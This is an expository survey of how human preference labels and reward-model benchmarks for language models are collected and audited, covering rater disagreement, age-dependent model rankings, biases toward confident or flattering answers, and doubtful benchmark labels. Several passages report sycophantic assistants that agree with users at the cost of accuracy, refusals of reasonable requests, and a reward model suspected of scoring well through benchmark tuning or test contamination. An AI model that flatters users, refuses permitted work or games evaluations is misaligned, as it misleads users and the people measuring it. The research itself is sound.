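| Which answer is more helpful? | 73% | 12% |
| Which answer is more informative? | 73% | 73% |
| Which answer is more supportive? | 12% | 12% |
| Which answer would you rather receive? | 38% | 38% |

A developer who asked only which answer was more helpful would conclude that the groups had opposite tastes. They might then build a personalized model that gives group 1 the cold answer, although most of that group would rather have B. If the groups did have opposite tastes, with group 1 caring only about information and group 2 only about support, the answers to the first three questions would be the same, but 73% of group 1 and 12% of group 2 would choose A on the last question too.

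Consistency checks can't detect raters who interpret a question in an unusual way but do so consistently, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for differential item functioning, comparing the factors across groups, or interviewing raters about how they understood the question. The statistical tests work only if both groups interpret some questions the same way, like the ones about information and support in the example.

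When developers let raters decide what "helpful" means, as Anthropic did in 2022, filtering the labels afterward can hide differences in how raters understood the word. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed best, and they dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The high agreement in the published dataset (weighted kappa of 0.89) therefore isn't good evidence that raters understood the task the same way.

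Different readings are easier to find when many raters judge the same items. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people judge whether each of 3,000 social media comments about immigration was racist. Each rater called between 379 and 1,575 of the comments racist. Differences in severity could explain much of this range, but not all of the disagreement. An item response model divided the raters into groups of six and four, and the two groups' scales of racism correlated at only 0.60. The groups disagreed most about politically charged comments.

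The ten raters had similar social backgrounds, so sorting them by demographic group might not have revealed the split. But the analysis used only their yes-or-no judgments of racism, so it can't show whether the groups defined racism differently or shared a definition and disagreed about what the comments implied.

### Rankings that change with age

In HUMAINE's main study, 23,404 people from the United States and Britain compared 28 language models, two at a time. They chose their own topics, and the software sent each message to both models. Petrova and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties, with adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. These adjustments can reveal differences that a pooled ranking would hide.

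They measured disagreement as the average number of places between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank. This average was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. Between the same age groups in Britain, it fell from second to tenth.

Sampling error would shift some rankings even if every group had the same preferences, especially among the many lower-ranked models that the study couldn't reliably distinguish. It probably doesn't explain why age made the most difference. There were fewer age groups than ethnic or political ones, so each age group probably had more data.

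Any of three differences between younger and older people could produce an average shift of 2.8 places in the rankings. They may like different things. They may have read the questions differently, with one group judging the overall winner mainly by information and the other mainly by manner. Or they may have talked to the models about different subjects. If younger people asked more often for help with writing and older people more often about their health, a model that was good at writing would rank higher among the young, even if everyone had the same tastes and understood the question the same way.

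The high rate of ties on trust, ethics and safety is ambiguous too. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test their safety. The question also combines three qualities, so a rater who found one model more honest and the other more cautious might have called it a tie.

All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Prolific sells access to study participants, so it has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that developers need demographically balanced samples. The dataset is public, so other researchers can check the results.

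To separate differences in taste from differences in interpretation and topic, researchers could show people of all ages the same saved conversations. They could ask which answer was more informative, which was more supportive and which the participant would rather receive, then interview some participants about what they took the words to mean. Each person would need to judge many pairs. HUMAINE contains 119,890 judgments, but each comparison involves five questions, so participants averaged only about one comparison each. That is too few to group raters by their patterns of answers, as Cucco and colleagues did.

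The public data allow a partial test. An analyst could find younger and older participants who gave the same verdicts on all four specific qualities and check whether they chose the same overall winner. If they did, the age difference would come from their judgments of those qualities or from their conversations. If they didn't, the two groups would be weighting the qualities differently, either because they care about different things or understand "overall" differently.

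## Surface features that sway raters

An answer's length or confident tone can still sway raters who agree on what "helpful" means, even if they agree that neither is part of it. Raters can also overlook things that are part of it, such as whether a date is correct. Messick described these two failures of validity. Both can affect a single label, as when the rater picked the confident but wrong answer about honey.

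Adding more raters doesn't solve either problem. Averaging doesn't remove a liking that every rater shares, and majority voting can make missed errors more common. Suppose each rater independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular factual error. A majority of three raters will notice it only 2.8% of the time. Any two of them will agree about the answer 82% of the time, almost always because both missed the error.

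### Confident tone and unnoticed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of raters checked 900 answers from that year's models for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

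The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write in different styles. Raters marked factual errors in the resulting 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

| Style the model was told to use | Raters' figure | Researchers' figure |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
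| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short, simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex and technical | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in the authoritative answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones. Raters marked errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often. They had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and their agreement about factual errors was good in the first part of the study (0.64, where 1 is perfect), so nobody could have told from their agreement that they were missing most of the errors.

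The figures are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style. Length also changed along with tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which might have made the remaining errors easier to spot.

### Flattery and agreement

More recent experiments have tested whether people reward an assistant for taking their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants read about a personal conflict in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then saw an AI response that either supported the narrator or sided with the community. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or less supportive assistant.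 In both experiments, people rated the supportive responses about 9% higher in quality. The same responses made them less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

Raters saw responses assigned at random, so the difference in ratings came from the responses and not from some raters liking flattery more than others. But the two kinds of response also gave different verdicts, so the effect reflects agreement and not just a flattering manner.

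Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version. People who used the accuracy-first version rated its respectfulness 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering version, and were less satisfied than people who used any other version.

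The policy questions were matters of opinion and the accuracy figures came from a separate test, so these participants weren't choosing falsehood over truth. The instructions changed tone and agreement together, so either could explain the ratings. The two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a great deal.

Friendliness alone may matter less. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in how helpful people thought the two were or how much they liked them.

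### Rewriting one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because the model had rewritten both versions, any side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel. For each feature, three raters judged each of 100 pairs.

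People mostly preferred lists, but they chose the flattering version only about half the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Cheng and colleagues, because flattery here often meant gushing praise for the question, whereas their supportive responses endorsed what the person had done. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

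In the reward model's training data, raters favored these features only slightly, if at all. For example, when just one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. They chose the answer with jargon less often when jargon was the main difference between the two. The answers with jargon in the training data may have had other qualities that raters liked, or raters may notice jargon more when little else differs.

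Changing only one feature is difficult. In the paper's example of added length, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions jogging, half an hour a day and cortisol. The additions include information and jargon as well as padding.

### Finding features nobody thought to test

All these experiments began with a suspicion about a particular feature. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find features without one. It has three steps:

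1. Software converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's represents how the two differ. A small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these verdicts match its numerical values better than chance would.
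3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning, after adjusting for the difference in word count.

Only the third step uses the raters' choices, so a developer can run the first two and see how the answers differ before paying for any labels. If no pair differs in political outlook, the labels can't reveal a preference about it.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. On average, the features gave about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting did well throughout, but most preferences were specific to one dataset. These are some of the estimated changes in win rate, in percentage points:

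| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
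| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Raters for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, favored answers that deflected unethical requests, while visitors to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) voted heavily against refusals, often in favor of an unsafe answer. The two groups most likely differed because they had different tasks. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, one part of HH-RLHF is labeled for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Someone judging harmlessness has good reason to reward a refusal, whereas LMArena's visitors bring their own requests and usually want them fulfilled. HH-RLHF's raters didn't like evasion in general either, as the second row shows.

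Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their method can therefore detect that raters prefer bold text, but not that they miss factual errors.

The researchers also stress that their features predict choices without necessarily causing them. For example, when they read the answers behind the −34 for sustainability, they found that the subject was mostly irrelevant to the question. Raters may have disliked the irrelevance rather than environmentalism, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject, even in answers to people who had asked about it.

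### What a length adjustment removes

Length causes the same difficulty, because long answers often contain more information. Suppose assistant A's answers average 100 more words and two more useful facts than assistant B's. Within each assistant's answers, every extra 100 words also brings two more facts. Each fact adds 0.4 to the log odds that raters choose an answer, while the length itself subtracts 0.2 per 100 words. A's lead in log odds is 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it wins 65% of comparisons.

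An analyst who suspects a bias toward length might fit this regression:

log odds that A wins = A's advantage + length effect × (extra words / 100)

These raters dislike length and choose A for its facts. The formula has no term for facts, so their effect ends up in the length term. The estimated length effect is 0.6 and A's estimated advantage is zero, so the adjusted ranking ranks the assistants equally. The analyst wrongly concludes that A wins only because it writes more.

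An experiment would reveal this. The analyst adds 100 words of filler to an answer, with no new facts, and asks raters to compare the two versions. The next table compares these raters with others who ignore facts and simply like longer answers:

| | Raters who want facts | Raters who like length |
|---|---|---|
| Length effect in the regression | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wins for a longer answer with two more facts | 65% | 65% |
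| Wins for an answer with 100 words of filler | 45% | 65% |

The regression gives the same result for both groups, and only the filler distinguishes them. The analyst can then replace the 0.6 in the formula with the experimental length effect of −0.2. A's advantage becomes 0.8, which equals the value of two extra facts.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) used this kind of design to test AI judges, with one set of pairs in which the longer answer was mostly filler and another in which it was more complete. Three of the judges favored the padded answers, but they also recognized the more complete ones, picking them 88% to 100% of the time. The design would work just as well with human raters.

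*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare anonymous models. When bold text was considered alone, an answer with one standard deviation more of it than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. Adjusting for other formatting reduced this to 19%, and also adjusting for length and linguistic features reduced it to 11%. For lists, the figure fell from 17% to 7% and then to about 2%. Answers with more bold text also tend to be longer and have more lists, so the estimate for each feature depends on which others are in the regression.

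The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. If it had removed only bias, the new ranking should have matched tests of ability more closely. For 38 of the models, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The first drop could easily be due to chance, and an index of ability leaves out much of what people want from a chat assistant. Still, the correlations are no evidence that the adjustment brought the ranking closer to ability. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

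### When features rarely come apart

Adding a term for facts to the regression would help only if some answers were long and empty, or short and full of facts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar put this in the terms of a medical trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. They set out three assumptions that are enough to let a developer read cause from ordinary preference data:

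1. The recorded label is the choice the rater makes on seeing that pair.
2. Nothing unrecorded influences both which pairs a rater sees and which answers the rater prefers.
3. Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

No dataset could satisfy the third assumption for whole texts, so a relaxed version applies only to combinations of the features that matter to raters. Even this is hard to satisfy, because some combinations, such as a complete but short answer, are rare.

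To see how much it matters, they computed artificial labels from each answer's existing scores for truthfulness and instruction following. They then trained reward models on pairs of answers, varying how strongly the differences in the two scores were correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, a reward model was right on 67.8% of new pairs like those in training, but on only 59.7% of pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. With no correlation in training, it was right on 64.5% of these conflicting pairs. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, so the high-correlation case is the normal one. More data of the same kind would help only slowly, because few pairs distinguish the two qualities.

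The second assumption often fails when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask technical questions and may like the jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model trained on their preferences could learn to favor jargon for everyone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case using a version of HH-RLHF with artificial labels added, so that every pair of responses was labeled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward models received the aim that applied as an input. In one training set, the aim always matched the type of prompt, as it did in the original data. When the researchers then swapped the aims, accuracy was below 55% for all three kinds of reward model they tried, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved when the training data mixed aims and prompt types.

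They therefore recommend collecting pairs that differ in a single feature and asking raters for their reasons. The exercise and cortisol example shows that it is hard to change only one feature, but even an imperfect rewrite separates features that almost always occur together in ordinary answers.

### When style is part of the answer

A good reply to all this is that people want style as well as substance. A list, for example, can make instructions easier to follow. Wang and colleagues argue that extra material can be better than too little, because skipping it is easier than asking a follow-up question, although this depends on how much the reader already knows. Tastes also differ. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, against the general trend.

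Treating such a preference as an error can make a reward model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their model to penalize all five features. Its disagreement with people fell sharply for vagueness and jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The original model's preference for lists already roughly matched people's, so it didn't need correcting.

Whether a feature is an artifact therefore depends on what the labels are for:

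| Purpose of the labels | Filler | Lists and bold text | Confident tone | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which answer users will choose | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Find out which answer is accurate | Artifact | Artifact | Artifact | Artifact |
| Find out which answer helps with a task | Artifact | Relevant if it makes the answer easier to use | Relevant if the answer is as reliable as it sounds | Usually an artifact |

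Even the first row needs care, because a first impression may not last. On Compar:IA, having more bold text than the competing response was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after one exchange but only 7% higher after several, adjusting only for other formatting. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so this doesn't prove that the appeal of bold text wears off. But developers shouldn't assume that votes after one exchange predict long-term satisfaction.

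If raters are meant to apply the developer's judgment, the developer's standards decide what is relevant. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which visitors had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the edited labels scored 46.2% on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, up from 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its other scores hardly changed. Reversing the labels was a correction for a developer who wants safe answers, but it would falsify the data for someone studying what LMArena's visitors want.

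## How reward model benchmarks label their answers

Benchmark makers also have to decide what it means to mark one answer in each set as better. They may take this label from people's votes, a program that runs code, a published answer key or another language model, and each source tests a reward model on something different.

### Who or what picks the better answer

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) describe where the labels in RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 came from. Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench 2, describe Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part based on votes and another on correctness.

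| Benchmark | What makes an answer the better one | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024), chat | Mostly, it came from the model with the much higher win rate, and people checked the ranking | Agreement about which model is better overall |
| RewardBench, hard chat | GPT-4 scored it higher, or its writer had the right instruction | Agreement with GPT-4, or attention to instructions |
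| RewardBench, safety | It refuses or complies as the makers think it should | Agreement with the makers' policy |
| RewardBench, reasoning | It passes tests (code) or is the reference solution (mathematics) | Correctness |
| PPE, human preference | A visitor to Chatbot Arena voted for it | Agreement with those visitors |
| PPE, correctness | It is right according to one of five existing tests | Correctness |
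| RM-Bench | It lacks a planted error (chat), passes tests (code), matches a key (mathematics) or refuses when it should (safety) | Mostly correctness, whatever the style |
| JudgeBench | It matches an answer key or passes tests, and a language model confirms this | Correctness of the final answer |
| RewardBench 2 | Depends on the domain | Mostly correctness |

Only the first part of PPE relies entirely on people's choices. Land and Bikel also list RewardBench's chat labels as human preferences, but their review of individual pairs suggests otherwise. Many of the prompts come from AlpacaEval, which gives each model an overall win rate but doesn't label individual answers. RewardBench pairs answers from two models with very different win rates and marks the stronger model's answers as better, with a manual check. One prompt asks the assistant to describe its emotions as a climber on the summit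 of Everest. The answer marked better begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the one marked worse plays the climber as requested.

Some of the hard chat labels are based on scores from GPT-4, which gave one answer in each pair 7 or 8 out of 10 and the other 5 or 6. In one pair, the question is about business etiquette in Japan. The higher-scoring answer is a long list that includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, which is roughly the opposite of the truth. The other answer is short and accurate, but a reward model that scores it higher is marked wrong.

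### RewardBench 2 by domain

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are real users' requests that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, but the criteria for a right answer differ greatly between the six domains.

For factuality (475 prompts), GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets where the two models disagreed. This filter removes many doubtful labels, but an error that both models missed remains in the labels. Some of the wrong answers came from models instructed to include subtle mistakes. Reward models detected these planted mistakes more easily than mistakes models made unprompted, so a benchmark with only planted mistakes would make reward models look better than they are.

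Each of the 160 instruction-following prompts includes an exact requirement, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and a program checks which answer meets it. All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a poor answer would sometimes meet the requirement while a good one broke it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

In mathematics (183), several models answered each question, and the most common answer became the answer key. A small language model checked which answers matched. Malik and colleagues then checked every item by hand, because even strong models are unreliable at this.

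For safety (450), GPT-4o applied rules about when an assistant should decline. Each set contains one response that declines, at least in part, and three that comply. A reward model that always favored refusals would therefore do very well, and this domain would never penalize it for favoring the refusal of a reasonable request. The reward model trained on votes from LMArena, where voters disliked refusals, favored compliance and scored far below chance. The researchers report checking every label, although Land and Bikel put the share checked at roughly half. One label they dispute favors a response that declines, on copyright grounds, to write a script for *Game of Thrones*.

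The Focus domain (495) tests whether an answer addresses the question. A language model rewrites the prompt slightly, and answers to the new version serve as wrong answers to the original. For example, a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 might be paired with an answer about the bomb's environmental effects. The researchers checked the method but not each item. RewardBench's hard chat category contains pairs made in a similar way, and one of them shows how the method can fail. The prompt asks why a user's 3D prints keep coming loose. The answer labeled right advises using a smooth surface and a compatible material. The answer labeled wrong, written for a slightly different question, recommends a glue stick, a hotter print bed and a wider base, which is much better advice.

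The last domain, Ties (102), has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be wider than the gaps among the right answers. If a reward model gives "red" 5 and "green" 4, it should give "brown" less than 3. Ties is the only domain that tests both the order of rewards and the size of the gaps between them, which affects reinforcement learning.

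The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as each Focus prompt.

### What a correctness key gains and leaves out

Malik and colleagues chose correctness as the standard to avoid subjective preferences and to test skills. With this standard, people can settle disputes about the answer key, because anyone can check, for example, whether each sentence ends with an emoji. A reward model also can't do well simply by reproducing its raters' habits, as it can on a test made of those raters' choices.

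But most of the benchmark does not compare two acceptable answers, such as a clear warning about honey and a muddled one. The safety domain also excludes subjective matters, ambiguous requests and requests that treat the assistant as a person, because people disagree about how an assistant should respond to them. These exclusions make the answer key easier to defend but remove many of the cases where a developer most needs to know what people prefer.

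The difference could matter in practice, because reward models that do well on correctness may not do well on preference. Malik and colleagues compared 17 reward models and found that RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the human votes in PPE and 0.95 with PPE's correctness part. However, three of the 17 were very weak models that the researchers had trained on reversed labels, and these did badly on everything. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.46 with the human votes, compared with 0.81 with the correctness part.

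Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 14 models. The lower correlation with votes doesn't prove that the two benchmarks test different qualities. The models' scores on the votes all lie between 59.5% and 63.5%, so random error in the votes could easily change their ranking. Still, the results don't support substituting one kind of test for the other when choosing among reasonably good reward models.

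### Shortcuts that correct labels leave open

In the mathematics half of RewardBench's reasoning category, the right answer is a reference solution and the wrong answer comes from a language model. Land and Bikel's method for detecting suspect items flagged only 4 of the 1,120 reasoning pairs it could analyze. But the two answers in a mathematics pair often look different. For one equation, the reference solution names a theorem and gives the roots in two sentences, while the model's answer works through every division.

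Suppose that in a benchmark of this kind the reference solution is the shorter answer in 90 of every 100 pairs. All the labels are correct. A program that counts words and picks the shorter answer scores 90% without doing any mathematics. Compare it with two reward models. The first recognizes the correct solution in 80% of pairs and guesses in the rest. The second recognizes it in only 40% and picks the shorter answer in the rest:

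| Method | Score on the benchmark | Score when length gives no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Counts words | 90% | 50% |
| Recognizes 80%, then guesses | 80% + 20% × 0.5 = 90% | 90% |
| Recognizes 40%, then counts words | 40% + 60% × 0.9 = 94% | 40% + 60% × 0.5 = 70% |

The model that is worse at mathematics ranks first. Experts could approve every label without discovering this, because the problem is that the answers also differ in other ways. A benchmark's makers can check for this problem by running the word counter and publishing its score next to those of the reward models.

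Differences in who wrote the answers can also mislead a judge. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) paired an existing correct solution with a failed attempt by GPT-4 for each of 310 difficult programming problems. Language model judges picked the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. All of them were OpenAI models, and the researchers suggest that they may have favored code resembling their own. When the judging system could run the code before deciding, accuracy rose to about 70%. GPT-4-style judges score above 97% on RewardBench's simpler coding pairs, so a high score there is weak evidence that a judge can recognize correct code in general.

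RM-Bench is designed to prevent reward models from identifying the right answer by style alone. It includes each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, the same style as the wrong answer in the normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in the hard pairs. A reward model that scored answers only by how elaborate their style is would get 100% on the easy pairs, 50% on the normal pairs and 0% on the hard pairs, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing.

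However, the makers sometimes made the right answers concise by reducing them to a single sentence. When a user asks how to cook escargot, the answer labeled right summarizes the recipe in one line, while the answer labeled wrong gives ingredients, measurements and an oven temperature. Every general-purpose language model that Land and Bikel tested preferred the full recipe. Their method flagged 32% of the hard chat pairs it could analyze, the highest share of any category.

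One could defend RM-Bench's labels as marking the answer without a planted error, which is what the benchmark was designed to test. Land and Bikel asked which answer was better overall, and the full recipe plainly is. A label that correctly marks the more accurate answer can therefore be wrong about which answer is more helpful.

A benchmark can also reward guessing the most common label. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench from existing ratings of six qualities, including correctness, complexity and verbosity, instead of a single choice between two answers. They trained a small classifier to predict each rating from a reward model's internal state. On the easy version of the complexity test, which has 1,038 responses and two possible labels, five reward models all scored exactly 90.9%. The most likely explanation is that the classifier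 gave nearly every response the same label, which would produce that score regardless of what the responses said.

### Benchmarks that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when most systems score too high for their scores to distinguish them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 chat models of various sizes into reward models, all of which scored about 90–95% on RewardBench's chat category. On the 280 chat pairs that Land and Bikel used, a score of 92% would have a margin of about 3 points either way from sampling error alone, so most of the differences between the 40 models could be due to chance.

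There is also little room for improvement. Land and Bikel's method flagged 26 of those 280 pairs. If about four-fifths of the flagged labels are doubtful, as in their benchmarks overall, a judge who disagreed with only the doubtful labels would score about 92%. A reward model that scores higher would be getting some of its points by agreeing with doubtful labels.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and its new version were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik's team had trained. They suspect that other developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark. The new version is harder, with scores about 20 points lower on average, but parts of it already left little room for improvement in 2025. The top reward model scored 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on safety, though only 66.3% on precise instructions.

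### Finding suspect labels with an item response model

Checking 20,000 labels by hand is rarely practical, so Land and Bikel looked for labels that strong models reject more often than weak ones. They collected the answers of 114 language models, six of them reward models, to 20,986 items from the four benchmarks in their study and three sets of factual multiple-choice questions. They removed items on which nearly all the models agreed or which ended in a tie, and fitted an extended version of the two-parameter item response model to the other 19,164:

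P(model agrees with the label) = c + (d − c) × sigmoid(a × (ability − b))

As before, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The new parameters are the floor c, the chance that a very weak model agrees with the label, and the ceiling d, the chance that a very strong model does. Agreement should rise with ability when the label is correct, but it often falls when the label is wrong, because stronger models are more likely to choose the other answer, which is better.

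Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that agreement can only rise with ability, and once with it fixed at 0, so that agreement can only fall. They flag the item if the falling curve fits better. Suppose the weaker half of the models agree with a label 60% of the time and the stronger half only 10%. The best-fitting rising curve is flat at 35%, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.65. A falling curve can pass through both points, which gives −0.50. The difference, 0.15, is the item's suspicion score, close to the 0.158 for the pair about Japanese etiquette.

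The method flagged 874 items. After reading other models' arguments for and against each label, GPT-5.4 judged the labels of 81% of the flagged items to be wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. These percentages imply that somewhat over 1,200 labels are doubtful, about 6–7% of those analyzed, and that the method finds a little more than half of them. The method is most reliable for the items it ranks as most suspicious. Among the top 200, excluding matters of taste, 95% of the labels were wrong.

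Only 0.5% of the multiple-choice questions were flagged as suspicious, compared with 6.6% of the items in the preference benchmarks. The share was 4% for RewardBench and 10% for RewardBench 2, which Land had helped to create. RewardBench 2 is harder, and a difficult item can be flagged when strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, as happened with six questions from GPQA, a science test whose answers experts had checked. The higher share therefore doesn't mean that RewardBench 2 has more than twice as many errors as RewardBench.

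The researchers also manually reviewed the highest-scoring items, more than 500 in all, and found three recurring problems. The most common was a labeling rule that didn't match the purpose of the task. In one JudgeBench pair, both answers correctly give a sum as 14 and neither gives the multiple-choice letter in the required form, but the answer key marks one right and the other wrong.

Other errors came from older tests. One calculus problem is to find how far a hawk's dropped prey travels before it hits the ground. The original answer was 209.1 meters, but a later test reused the problem with 198.7 marked as correct, and the mistake carried over into JudgeBench. The other answer in the JudgeBench pair is 202.7 meters, so a reward model has to choose between two wrong answers.

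In the third group, no answer was clearly best. For example, two slogans for an environmental charity differed only in how poetic they were. Such pairs can be useful in training, where there are many of them and random choices average out, but a benchmark scores each one as if it had a right answer.

GPT-5.4 may not be an independent check on the errors, because the method already relies on strong models' judgments. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspect items, but strong models could still share a bias. The manual review is better evidence, particularly for errors that anyone can verify, such as a program that returns one number when the user asked for two.

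The highest-scoring reward model on RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, agreed with flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Between 5% and 10% of the RewardBench 2 items that Land and Bikel analyzed are suspect, depending on the threshold. The 40 extra points of agreement on those items could therefore add 2 to 4 points to the model's score, which led the ranking by 2.0 points.

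One explanation is that the model's training set of 40 million pairs included test items or data derived from them. Its developers may also have tuned it to the benchmark, or it may have learned the same rules of thumb that produced the bad labels. The developers haven't released the training data, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### What three AI arbitrators made of human labels

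The test set of Anthropic's HH-RLHF also serves as a benchmark, and its labels are all human choices. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched its 8,552 pairs for errors in two stages.

First, they had a language model estimate how likely the recorded choice was, both without an example and with one labeled pair at a time from the 15 most similar prompts. If the examples greatly lowered the estimate, the label conflicted with the labels on similar prompts. An unusually large increase was also suspicious, because it typically meant that the initial estimate was very low. The researchers kept the 450 pairs with the most extreme changes.

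Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each of these pairs with the neighbor that conflicted with it most and decided whether either label was wrong. It confirmed 191 errors, some of them in the neighbors. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same cases, the number fell sharply:

| Standard of proof | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 191 |
| At least two of the three arbitrators | 118 |
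| All three | 38 |

All three arbitrators gave the same verdict in only 48% of cases. Song and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how readily the arbitrators called a label wrong. This is the same problem as rater severity, and it means that the number of "errors" in the test set depends heavily on who judges the labels.

Gemini also marked the human label as wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 31.5% of the flagged ones, so the search finds more disputed labels than random selection would. But if 18.4% of all the labels were wrong, the test set would contain nearly 1,600 errors. Ordinary disagreement is a more natural explanation for many of these cases. OpenAI's raters, judging a different set of answers, disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time, and nobody treated every disagreement as a mistake.

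Some apparent contradictions may come from HH-RLHF's separate instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness. If one rater prefers an answer that complies with a dangerous request and another prefers a refusal to a similar request, both may have followed their instructions correctly. Song and colleagues count preferences for answers with harmful instructions over safe refusals among the errors they found in the training data, but some of those labels could have come from raters following the helpfulness instructions.

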